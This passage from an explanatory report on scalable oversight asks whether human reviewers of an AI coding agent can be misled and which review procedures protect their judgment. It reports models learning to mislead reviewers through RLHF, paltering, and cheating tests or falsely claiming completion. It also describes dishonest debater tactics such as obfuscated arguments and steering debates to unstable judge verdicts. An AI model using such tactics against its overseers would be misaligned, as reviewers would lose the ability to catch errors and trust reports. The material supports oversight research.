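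Requiring the agent to report every result would fix the problem of the three passes, but the agent could still gain an advantage by choosing which tests to run. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor must by law report everything he finds, and his advantage comes from deciding whom to question and which forensic tests to order. The engineer would need evidence from a source the agent doesn't control, which a course can't give her.

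### A program that learned to steer people

The sender in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model can calculate the best rule because it knows the receiver's threshold. Nobody has a formula for how a real reviewer decides, but a program can learn from data how people respond.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan built such a program in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They first trained a neural network on records of 484 players to predict people's choices in a simple game. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer this simulated player towards a target. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

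In the game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. The adversary decided in advance when each square would give a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It could therefore influence people only through timing, which affected how many of each square's rewards they received. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect if the squares were equally good.

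A second experiment was closer to a monitor's job. People saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common kind but not for the rare kind, which made up about 10%. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and received no information about the person playing. People made 11.7 errors on average when the adversary chose the order, against 9.5 when it was random. This suggests that order can affect whether people respond correctly to separate items, whereas the belief-adjustment model describes how the order of evidence changes one opinion. A monitor who approves nearly everything and must occasionally withhold approval might be vulnerable in the same way.

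In the third experiment, people decided how much money to entrust to the adversary over ten rounds, and the adversary decided how much to return. A version trained to maximise its own earnings took more from people than a version trained for fairness. The fairness version narrowed the gap between the two sides' earnings, so the method can also serve people's interests.

The participants were online workers playing simple games for small payments, not experts evaluating written work. Dezfouli called the research theoretical in a 2021 CSIRO news release, *AIs influence on human decision making*. The steering also depended on a good model of the people being steered. When the researchers took an adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm and tried it on simulated humans, the target's share was only 58%. An AI agent would presumably need plenty of data about reviewers to steer them in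 a similar way.

Developers already collect such data when they gather ratings for RLHF, and training a model on those ratings could teach it to steer reviewers even if no one intended it.

### What happened when models trained on approval

Wen and colleagues found that reviewers made more mistakes after models had trained for approval. They also measured the share of wrong answers that these reviewers accepted. The table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

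| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading comprehension | General preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The 35 reviewers on the reading task were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and had three minutes per question. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of reviewers in the three setups, so the results don't come from a few easily misled reviewers. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. On the reading task, the trained models supported wrong answers with selected or invented evidence that reviewers found more convincing than before.

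When models rewarded for actual correctness were wrong, they misled reviewers far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the other models misleading.

Later work has cast doubt on how ordinary the training was. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the original study's code and found that the software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained the answer. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it because it never saw the story, so a plausible argument was the main thing it could reward.

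The critics repeated the training for the general reward with a newer model, full stories and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw reward hacking, in which the reward rises while performance on the real task falls. In a control run, they kept the newer model but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking didn't return. So the change of model or prompt must have mattered too, although the critics attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information.

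The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that cutting texts is common in practice, and that they deliberately hid the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. I find this only partly convincing. A developer who wanted a model to answer questions about stories would surely let it read them. But raters can't reliably reward correctness on tasks that are too hard for them to check, and those are the tasks people want scalable oversight for.

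The reading results are therefore weak evidence about what normal training does. The programming result holds up better. The software also truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. They didn't repeat the programming experiment or rerun any of the tests on people. So nobody has overturned the finding that these reviewers accepted more wrong answers, but we don't know how often that would happen with a well-built training setup.

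*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a simulated marketplace, the model also made more unverified claims and did more paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Reporting only the three passes out of ten would be paltering. These results describe what the model wrote and don't show how often it led an expert to a wrong verdict.

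### Do errors collect where reviewers miss them?

Bowkis and colleagues argued in May 2026 that training AI systems that do safety research to win approval concentrates their errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. The argument applies to tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed, so approval doesn't reliably indicate correctness. Further training could make the remaining errors even harder to spot. All of this could happen without the AI scheming.

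Part of the argument applies to any review, whether the work is by humans or AI. Say a body of work contains 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. That leaves 5 obvious and 40 subtle errors, so the subtle share rises from 50% to 89%. The work still improves, because the total falls from 100 errors to 45. Bowkis and colleagues think the problem is worse for AI work because training optimises it for approval much more heavily.

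The more worrying possibility is that training adds errors of the kind reviewers miss. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this happens in an idealised model of training against a fixed checker, such as a set of software tests. Let p be the share of all answers that the checker accepts, and q the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. Then

share of answers that are correct = p × (1 − q)

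Suppose a checker never rejects a correct answer. If training raises the share of answers it accepts from 50% to 60%, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong goes from 10% to 20%, then the share of all answers that are correct rises from 45% to 48%. If the share of accepted answers that are wrong goes to 30% instead, the share of all answers that are correct falls to 42%, even though the checker accepts more answers than before.

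Moya and colleagues show that q, the concentration of hidden errors, doesn't have to grow. Training rewards wrong answers that the checker accepts along with correct ones, which pushes q up, and this push gets stronger as q grows. A second influence can raise or lower q, depending on whether the changes that make correct answers more common than rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. For example, if learning to write good code makes a model less likely to use a shortcut that passes the tests, the second influence can outweigh the first.

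Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, looked for such growth in a preregistered experiment and didn't find it. Small coding models trained on 250 programming tasks, with rewards based on either the usual three or so tests per task or about a hundred extra tests. In the main model, about 48% of the programs that were rewarded by the usual tests but failed the extra ones were actually wrong, while the rest failed for reasons such as flaws in the extra tests. But the share of programs rewarded despite failing the extra tests stayed flat in two families of models and declined in a third, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. On new tasks, models trained on the usual tests did only 0.2 percentage points worse than those trained on the extra tests.

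This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' result on difficult competition programming problems, but the tasks may explain the difference. Zhang's tasks were short and relatively basic, so writing a correct program may often have been the easiest way to earn the reward. Zhang also measured whether programs passed the tests, not whether they convinced a person, and makes no claims about larger models or longer training.

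Errors can also become harder to catch without any training on approval. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), the same AI checker missed 12% of a very small model's wrong answers to maths problems and 55% of those from a model about 28 times as large. The checker had no part in training either model. More capable models seem to make subtler mistakes. A stronger checker missed only about 5% of wrong answers on a harder set of problems, but judging by its overall rejection rate, it also rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones.

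This finding is probably the more important one for the bank. The engineer could miss a larger share of errors when the bank switches to a better agent, even if the agent's developers never trained it on her verdicts. She might still let fewer bad changes through in total, because a better agent makes fewer mistakes, but her past catch rate would be a poor guide to what share of those mistakes she would catch.

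*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automated checkers, helps explain the mixed results. It concludes that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on how common they are than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors the model can exploit may stop it improving or make it much worse. The evidence is strong in only a few settings, and none of it concerns trained human experts. If the finding also holds for people, a blind spot shared by every engineer at the bank would be more dangerous than a larger number of individual slips. A course that taught everyone the same checks could make the slips rarer but leave the shared blind spot in place.

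### Present models and reviewers who learn

Current models may not do much of this. Bowkis and colleagues write that misalignment in models of early 2026 was often easy to catch, because the models stated their intentions in their reasoning or did something obviously deceptive. They report that on coding tasks designed to be impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Those rates are high, but the evaluators caught the behaviour. The figures can't show how many subtler errors the evaluators missed.

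A model's selection of evidence can also mislead a reviewer when the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. A one-page report on 900 lines of code and ten test results has to leave things out. If past raters preferred confident reports, the agent may have learned to omit the doubtful parts, just as it learned to use headings. Bayesian persuasion and Dezfouli's adversary show how far deliberate optimisation could go in principle, but they don't describe what a typical coding agent does today.

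The optimisation argument also tends to leave out that a reviewer could learn from errors she missed when they are discovered later. Bowkis and colleagues accept that later results correct mistakes in most fields, but they worry about safety research because a wrong assessment there could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anybody finds the mistake.

To learn sooner, the bank would have to look for missed errors among the work it has already approved. It can't find them in the approval records, because Moya and colleagues prove that a checker's own record looks the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. Rajput and colleagues saw this problem in one training run, where the error rate measured through their checker stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. In Moya and colleagues' experiments, auditing whether some of the accepted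 answers were actually correct and using the results in training reduced accepted errors and increased the number of correct answers.

The same audits could train the engineer, but she would need a lot of them. In the earlier example of 2,000 changes, she approves 8 bad ones and 1,584 good ones before taking any course. An auditor who picks approved changes at random will therefore find about one missed error for every 199 changes checked. To give her 20 examples to learn from, the bank would have to audit nearly 4,000 changes, each more thoroughly than she could in her half hour. It could save effort by focusing on risky changes, such as those that affect permissions, but then she would learn little about mistakes in places nobody thought to look.

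## Do debate and other oversight methods correct for judges' biases?

The engineer at the bank has so far heard only the agent's side. The bank could add a second AI that reads the same code and argues for rejecting it.

In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer, and a judge, who can often question it, decides whether to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the judge's position. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between AIs in 2018. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. If so, the honest side has an advantage, and training AIs to win debates should make them more truthful.

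Debate resembles consider-the-opposite, except that a second AI gives the judge the opposing reasons. It can open line 640 and tell the engineer that the deleted check controlled who could issue refunds. She may still dismiss what it tells her, or believe it when it is wrong, so researchers have to test debate on people.

### A flattering comparison

Early tests asked judges questions about a story they couldn't read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two of these tests. Short debates didn't help judges in 2022, but Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy when the debaters had access to the story. Many of the judges' errors in Michael's consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) reported up to 88% accuracy for human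 judges of AI debates. They also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate.

That last result depends on how researchers set up consultancy. They usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores about 50%. This makes it easy to compare right and wrong advice, but the bank's agent is right much more than half the time. If 95 of its 100 changes are sound, she would be right 95 times by approving everything. A second AI that raised her accuracy from 60% to 70% in an experiment where the consultant was wrong half the time might not help her with the agent.

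### When the AI is usually right

Recchia and colleagues made the comparison harder by using open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it favours. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. After a first guess, they questioned a GPT-3.5 chatbot and answered again. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants also read an AI-written argument for each answer before the conversation, which amounts to a one-round debate.

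Questioning the chatbot raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the chatbot alone would have scored 75%. People answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the chatbot's original answer was wrong. Their overall score implies that they answered wrongly in about 100 of the 576 cases where it was right. They therefore lost more by rejecting correct answers than they gained by catching errors.

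People deferred less to the chatbot when they had read both arguments. Based on the average shift in each group, someone who started undecided would have ended up 83% confident in the chatbot's answer after only questioning it, but 74% confident after also reading the arguments. People who had read both arguments were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Across all questions, their accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit.

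It is unclear whether the arguments made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones or only less willing to accept any answer. The researchers had expected the arguments to reduce people's trust in wrong answers more than in right ones. They found no significant evidence of this, but also no clear loss of accuracy on questions the chatbot had right. The benefit on wrong answers came from an unplanned analysis. The people who read both arguments also had slightly worse Brier scores, partly because the chatbot was right three times out of four, so doubting it usually worsened the score.

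In 20 of the 72 cases where people caught the chatbot's error, the chatbot itself had switched to supporting the right answer. In another 40, people got it to contradict itself, worked out the right answer from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives competently or one whose mistaken beliefs are consistent.

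In their second study, people had more time and a source of evidence that the AI didn't control. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions from the same fields. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of points to look up to check its own answer.

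The guidance didn't help. People who received it got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Among the first 67 participants, the guided group did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). That difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who worked under revised instructions and earned a bonus for each correct answer. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help a non-expert's research, so better guidance might have helped.

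People also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong and even when they could earn the bonus. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suggest that people grew more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. Similarly, the engineer might become more confident that the deleted check was a duplicate after finding that three of the files the agent referenced existed.

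Another possible explanation is that the evidence online pointed the wrong way on some questions, which would also have misled people who never saw GPT-4's answer. Ten people researched the questions without any AI, and they also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was tiny, and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if seeing an answer first pulls everyone toward the model's own accuracy, which helps weak researchers and holds back strong ones. If that is right, reading the agent's verdict before looking at the code would hurt experts most.

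### What the judges already knew

More encouragingly, Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who talked to a model did better than either the people or the model alone, on both factual questions and reading comprehension. They suggested that people succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that longer conversations were associated with less accurate answers to the factual questions. People who answered correctly took an average of 4.5 turns, and those who answered wrongly took 5.6. In a replication, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. People may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest.

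That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person has no skill at judging arguments. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 questions, and someone knows the answers to 20 of them and nothing about the others. If the model is equally accurate on both groups, she can answer her 20 herself, copy the model on the other 80 and score 76. But if a later model also gets her 20 right, it will score 76 by itself, and her answers will no longer improve the result.

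The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since hard questions could cause both long conversations and wrong answers. It also doesn't cover the reading task, where accuracy wasn't clearly related to conversation length and people working with the model still did better than the model alone. But it fits the first of the newer studies, in which people knew little about the subjects and failed to beat the chatbot. The engineer might catch some of the agent's errors today because she remembers an old refund system that the agent has never seen, but the bank couldn't count on that once the agent had access to the same records.

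### Judges with strong opinions

A judge who already has an opinion might listen only to the side she agrees with. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19. The researchers selected 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. These judges rated claims as true or false before and after three rounds with either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters. The consultants and debaters could cite sources and answer the judge's questions. The researchers analysed 448 consultant sessions and 448 debates.

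| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. The study emphasises the larger benefit to mainstream judges, whose final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, compared with 4.7 points for sceptics. That gap was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. When a consultant wrongly contradicted a judge who had been right, mainstream judges gave up the right answer 60% of the time and sceptics 39% of the time.

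Consultancy also left people badly overconfident. Their Brier score was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every answer a probability of 50%. After debate their score was 0.231, so their confidence still wasn't very informative.

The experiment is a weaker test of whether debate corrects bias than it seems, because the sceptics were almost as accurate as the mainstream judges to begin with. Their general beliefs about COVID-19 evidently didn't mislead them much on these claims, so debate had little bias of that kind to correct.

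Carro and colleagues dealt with this by writing questions where a false general belief makes a specific false answer more tempting. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Across five experiments, they collected 507 judgments on ten topics in science and technology from people recruited online. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. In the main comparison, 92 people read a debate and 80 questioned a consultant.

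Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant increase, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. Much of the difference between these changes comes from the debate group's low starting point, and the gap between the final scores could be due to chance. The changes of mind are more informative. Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. After consultancy, 16 of 39 switched to the right answer and 18 of 41 switched to the wrong one. Debate therefore seems to have made people more selective about when to change their minds.

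The true gain is probably smaller than 16 points. In two other experiments, people read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others, and pooling all three groups gives a rise from about 48% to 59%. In the main comparison, most people who began with the false general belief were still wrong after a capable AI argued for the truth. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, but that change wasn't significant on its own after correction for multiple tests.

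After consultancy, confidence rose by 16 points on a 100-point scale, but accuracy didn't improve. After debate, confidence rose by 10 points. Confidence also rose when people discussed the debate with others, while accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%. The researchers also combined people's separate verdicts into votes by groups of three. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time and votes weighted by confidence 65.3%, but that is a difference of only two groups out of 72.

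The table sets the final results of the three experiments beside what a judge would have scored by always believing the single AI.

| Experiment | Always believing the single AI | Judges who heard one side | Judges who heard both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 75% | 69% | 73% |
| Rahman and colleagues | about 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | about 50% | 49% | 58% |

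In the two experiments with clear gains from hearing both sides, the single AI was wrong about half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model, and neither of the other two experiments made that comparison. For the bank, this suggests that a second AI should help the engineer when she has no good reason to trust the first, but nobody has shown that it helps when the first is nearly always right. None of the judges were specialists evaluating work in their own field.

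Replacing the engineer with an AI judge might not solve the problem. When Carro and colleagues ran their debates before eight AI models that had no instructions about what to believe, only GPT-5.2 became significantly more accurate, and several models got worse. Debate may also help less as the systems under review improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues (2025) that compared four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but all four games succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

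### Pinning down a dishonest debater

An average gain of ten points is not enough for a system that has to catch rare, dangerous changes. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a stricter target that researchers at OpenAI had in 2019. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. People played the AIs in these debates about physics puzzles, with one arguing honestly and the other defending a wrong answer.

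Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. They also often controlled the framing by breaking the problem down in the wrong way, then making claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack this framing than when they made their own case. The bank's second AI should therefore give its own account of what the change does, as well as its objections to the agent's report.

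The researchers responded by having the debaters pick one disputed claim in each round and argue only about that claim in the next, until the judge had a narrow question to settle. This made evasion harder but exposed a problem with ambiguous words. For example, the agent could tell the engineer that the change is safe because the deleted check was a duplicate. If the second AI disputes that there was a duplicate, the agent can point to the login check, which has a similar name. If the second AI disputes that the change is safe, the agent can answer as though "duplicate" had meant another check on refunds.

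Cross-examination is meant to stop this. Under the rules, a copy of the debater is saved when it makes a claim, and the opponent can later question that copy, which has no access to the argument since then. Here, the second AI asks the copy which check the claim referred to. If the answer is the login check, the engineer can see that refunds are unprotected. If the answer is another refund check, she can look for it and find that it doesn't exist. If several copies give different answers, the second AI shows her the contradiction.

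Human debaters can't be copied, so the OpenAI team approximated cross-examination with rules about backtracking and good faith. They found this promising in practice, but AISI notes that more recent experiments, such as Michael's, haven't used cross-examination, and asks researchers to test whether the benefit replicates. An AI debater is much easier to copy, so the bank could try cross-examination.

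### Flaws that nobody can find

Cross-examination works on a debater who knows what she is hiding. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a harder case called an obfuscated argument, a long argument in which a few steps are false but neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can say only that each step has a small chance of being false.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a very large number whose prime factors are too hard to find. The honest debater uses a standard test to prove that the factors exist. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because anyone can see that the dishonest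 argument rests on a much harder problem. But in their physics debates, they found they could construct dishonest arguments that looked just like honest ones.

The dishonest debater can pick a supporting claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. She then supports that claim with further claims chosen in the same way, and so on. She never has to know which claims are false, so she can't accidentally reveal them.

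Suppose the agent defends its change with a 200-step argument in which one step is false. If the engineer checks ten steps at random, she has a 5% chance of finding the false one. The other 95% of the time, all ten steps hold up, just as they would if the argument were sound. She would have to check 180 steps to have a 90% chance of finding the flaw, so the debate would save her very little work.

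Debiasing can't help here, because the engineer isn't making a reasoning mistake. She also can't reject every long argument that might contain a flaw, since honest arguments about complicated software are also long. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be reliable only for arguments that are short enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, proposes a way around part of the problem. The first AI still breaks its argument into steps, but the second estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of having to find the false one. The first AI earns a reward only if it can predict whether an estimate is too high or too low, and the reward increases with the size of the error. In the 200-step case, the second AI could put every step at 99.5%. If the first AI doesn't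 know which step is false either, it can't gain much by challenging those estimates. The result is a mathematical proof under stated assumptions, and AISI notes that nobody has tested the method on people.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes relying less on the judge by having the AIs work to resolve their disagreement, an approach borrowed from mediation. The hope is that following the truth is the most efficient way to resolve it. But two AIs with the same blind spot could agree on the same wrong answer, and the judge would then hear no opposing case.

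### Would a small change alter the verdict?

Debate also assumes that the engineer's verdict is stable, so that a small difference in what she sees won't lead to a very different decision. If she would reject the change when the agent speaks first but approve it when the agent speaks second, her verdict depends on the speaking order. AISI lists the stability of verdicts among its open questions, says it knows of no earlier work on it, and asks for experiments with people.

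Existing experiments mostly try to cancel out order effects. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time, because earlier research suggested that taking turns favours the second speaker, and they produced every debate with the two sides in both positions. This keeps an order effect from distorting the average, but individual verdicts can still depend on the order. Judges who favour the first side, for example, would lean toward the right answer in half the debates and the wrong answer in the other half.

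Structured debate could make a small instability in a judge's answers matter more. Suppose the engineer's judgment depends on the wording for only 1 claim in 50. A randomly chosen claim would rarely be one of these, but a debater who knows which claims they are can try to steer the debate to one of them, and her answer on that narrow question then decides the whole debate. The OpenAI rules allowed for this by letting the dishonest debater choose which dispute to pursue.

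The experiments by Rahman and Carro used ordinary models that were instructed to debate but not trained to beat these judges. Carro and colleagues describe their results as evidence about average cases, not about the worst claims an adversary could find. They also mention an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

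To test how stable judges' verdicts are, researchers could show recorded debates about real code changes to two random groups of engineers. The second group would see each debate with one sentence reworded or the speakers swapped, and the researchers would compare how many engineers in each group approve the code. They could then give an AI the engineers' earlier verdicts to learn from and let it choose the rewording.

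## Which review procedures protect judgment when training is not enough?

If swapping two speakers can change the engineer's verdict, another training course may not help her, since philosophers who had studied such biases still showed them. The bank can instead change what she sees, when she sees it and who else looks at the code. Each of these safeguards has drawbacks, and researchers have tested some much better than others.

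### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The easiest safeguard is to hide the agent's 2% estimate until the engineer has read the code and entered her own. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's answers alongside the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before the AI's answers appeared, and could then change it.

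When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged before seeing it. The gap came mostly from findings that weren't critical to the animal's health. It was smaller on critical findings (67% and 65%), perhaps because the radiologists took more care with them.

The radiologists who judged first were less anchored, but their diagnoses were no more accurate overall. On the clearest findings, they did better than the others when the AI was wrong (66% correct against 62%) but worse when it was right (94% against 96%). Across all findings, they were right 90% of the time, the others 91%, and the AI alone 94%. The experiment was too small to detect such slight differences in accuracy.

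Judging first took no extra time; both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the radiologists who judged first made very little use of the AI, changing only 70 of their 10,560 answers and keeping about 95% of the answers that the AI disagreed with. Their first answers may have become the new anchors. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar result among students acting as jurors, whose tentative verdicts influenced their final ones.

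Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found much the same trade-off among 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave wrong advice a quarter of the time. Some people saw its advice at once, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. The table combines those last three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another.

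| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Answer first, wait or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three designs prevented many errors when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy hardly changed. This implies people did roughly five points worse with these designs when the AI was right. People also found the designs more complex. Those who enjoy thinking hard benefited the most from them.

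For the bank, having the engineer judge first is most useful when a wrong approval would do serious damage or when nobody knows the agent's record. The engineer shouldn't just pick one of the two estimates. If she entered 15% and the agent's figure is 2%, the software could ask her to find the lines of code that explain the difference. Over time, the stored estimates would also show whether the engineer or the agent tends to be more accurate.

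### Unmasking the evidence in stages

Forensic laboratories have a more elaborate version of this safeguard. A fingerprint examiner who has seen a suspect's clear print may start to see its features in a smudged crime-scene mark. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI wrongly matched a print to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Biased and Biasing* quotes an account that links the FBI laboratory's later focus on a linear approach partly to official findings about circular reasoning in that case.

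Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, call their version linear sequential unmasking. The examiner analyses the crime-scene mark alone, records what she finds and how confident she is, and only then sees the suspect's print. An earlier procedure let examiners make any number of changes afterwards, provided they documented them. Dror and colleagues object that documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. They suggest capping the number of changes, or allowing additions but no deletions. If the examiner was originally certain, the laboratory could also forbid the change or have the mark reviewed by a second examiner who doesn't know about it.

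At the bank, the engineer would first see the changed code without the agent's comments, and record her concerns and her confidence in each. She would see the test results next and the agent's report last, so the agent's explanation couldn't shape her first reading of the code. If she had been certain that line 640 removed a needed check, and the explanation changed her mind, a colleague who hadn't read it would look at the line. However, she would find the 900 lines harder to understand without knowing what they are for.

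The 2015 proposal included no test data, and a later test of its central idea was discouraging. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people, mostly without relevant experience, to assess a fictitious sex offender's risk of reoffending. Participants applied a standard risk scale, learned that the correct result was a below-average risk, and then said how closely their own assessment would follow it. Some also read facts that the scale doesn't use, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim.

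| When people read the irrelevant facts | Share whose assessment departed from the scale |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| Before using the scale | 76% |
| After using the scale | 72% |

Nearly all the departures were upward. Withholding the irrelevant facts helped a lot, but delaying them had no clear benefit. Even when the facts were withheld, almost half the participants departed from the scale, so hiding information didn't remove the beliefs they already held.

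Critics replied that the full method would exclude irrelevant facts altogether, and that real experts don't receive the correct score partway through. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, accept that they tested only one part of the method and did not test experts. They also argue that psychologists who assess offenders often can't avoid seeing the whole file.

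Because everybody learned the correct score, late facts could affect only how much weight people gave it. Delaying such facts might still protect the first analysis of a fingerprint or a piece of code. But if the engineer gives one overall rating after reading everything, the agent's report can influence that rating however late it arrives. The bank should keep her early findings as part of the decision and permanently remove anything she doesn't need.

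A machine's confidence score is probably worth hiding from reviewers. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a perpetrator's face and three possible matches with randomly assigned confidence scores. People rated the face with the high score as looking most like the perpetrator. The fingerprint system described in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* hides the reference print until the examiner has analysed the mark. Its operators are also considering removing the scores and shuffling the candidates, but the effects still need research.

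The best order for what remains is harder to decide. An expanded version of the method recommends starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant evidence, but these criteria can conflict. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's testimony. Nineteen would read the interview transcript first, then watch the recording and read the suspect's statement last. Sixteen would start with the recording instead. Some preferred the recording because it was the original evidence, while others worried that the child's visible emotions would bias them.

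Even the direction of an order effect is hard to predict. In *Law and order effects*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues expected early evidence to have the most influence on 407 law students judging a murder case, but late evidence influenced them most.

### Two reviewers and two orders

If the bank doesn't know which order is safest, it can use more than one. Suppose the engineer reads the four reassuring test results and then the note about the missing permission check, while a colleague reads the note first. They see identical material and don't see each other's ratings. With the strengths assumed earlier, the belief-adjustment model predicts that the engineer will end up 35% confident that the change is safe and her colleague 81%. The 46-point gap would be a sign that the order mattered.

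It wouldn't be proof, because he might simply be more lenient than she is. The bank can separate the two explanations by assigning the orders at random over many changes. Let the gap be his average rating minus hers:

gap when she reads the bad news last = difference in leniency + order effect

gap when she reads the bad news first = difference in leniency − order effect

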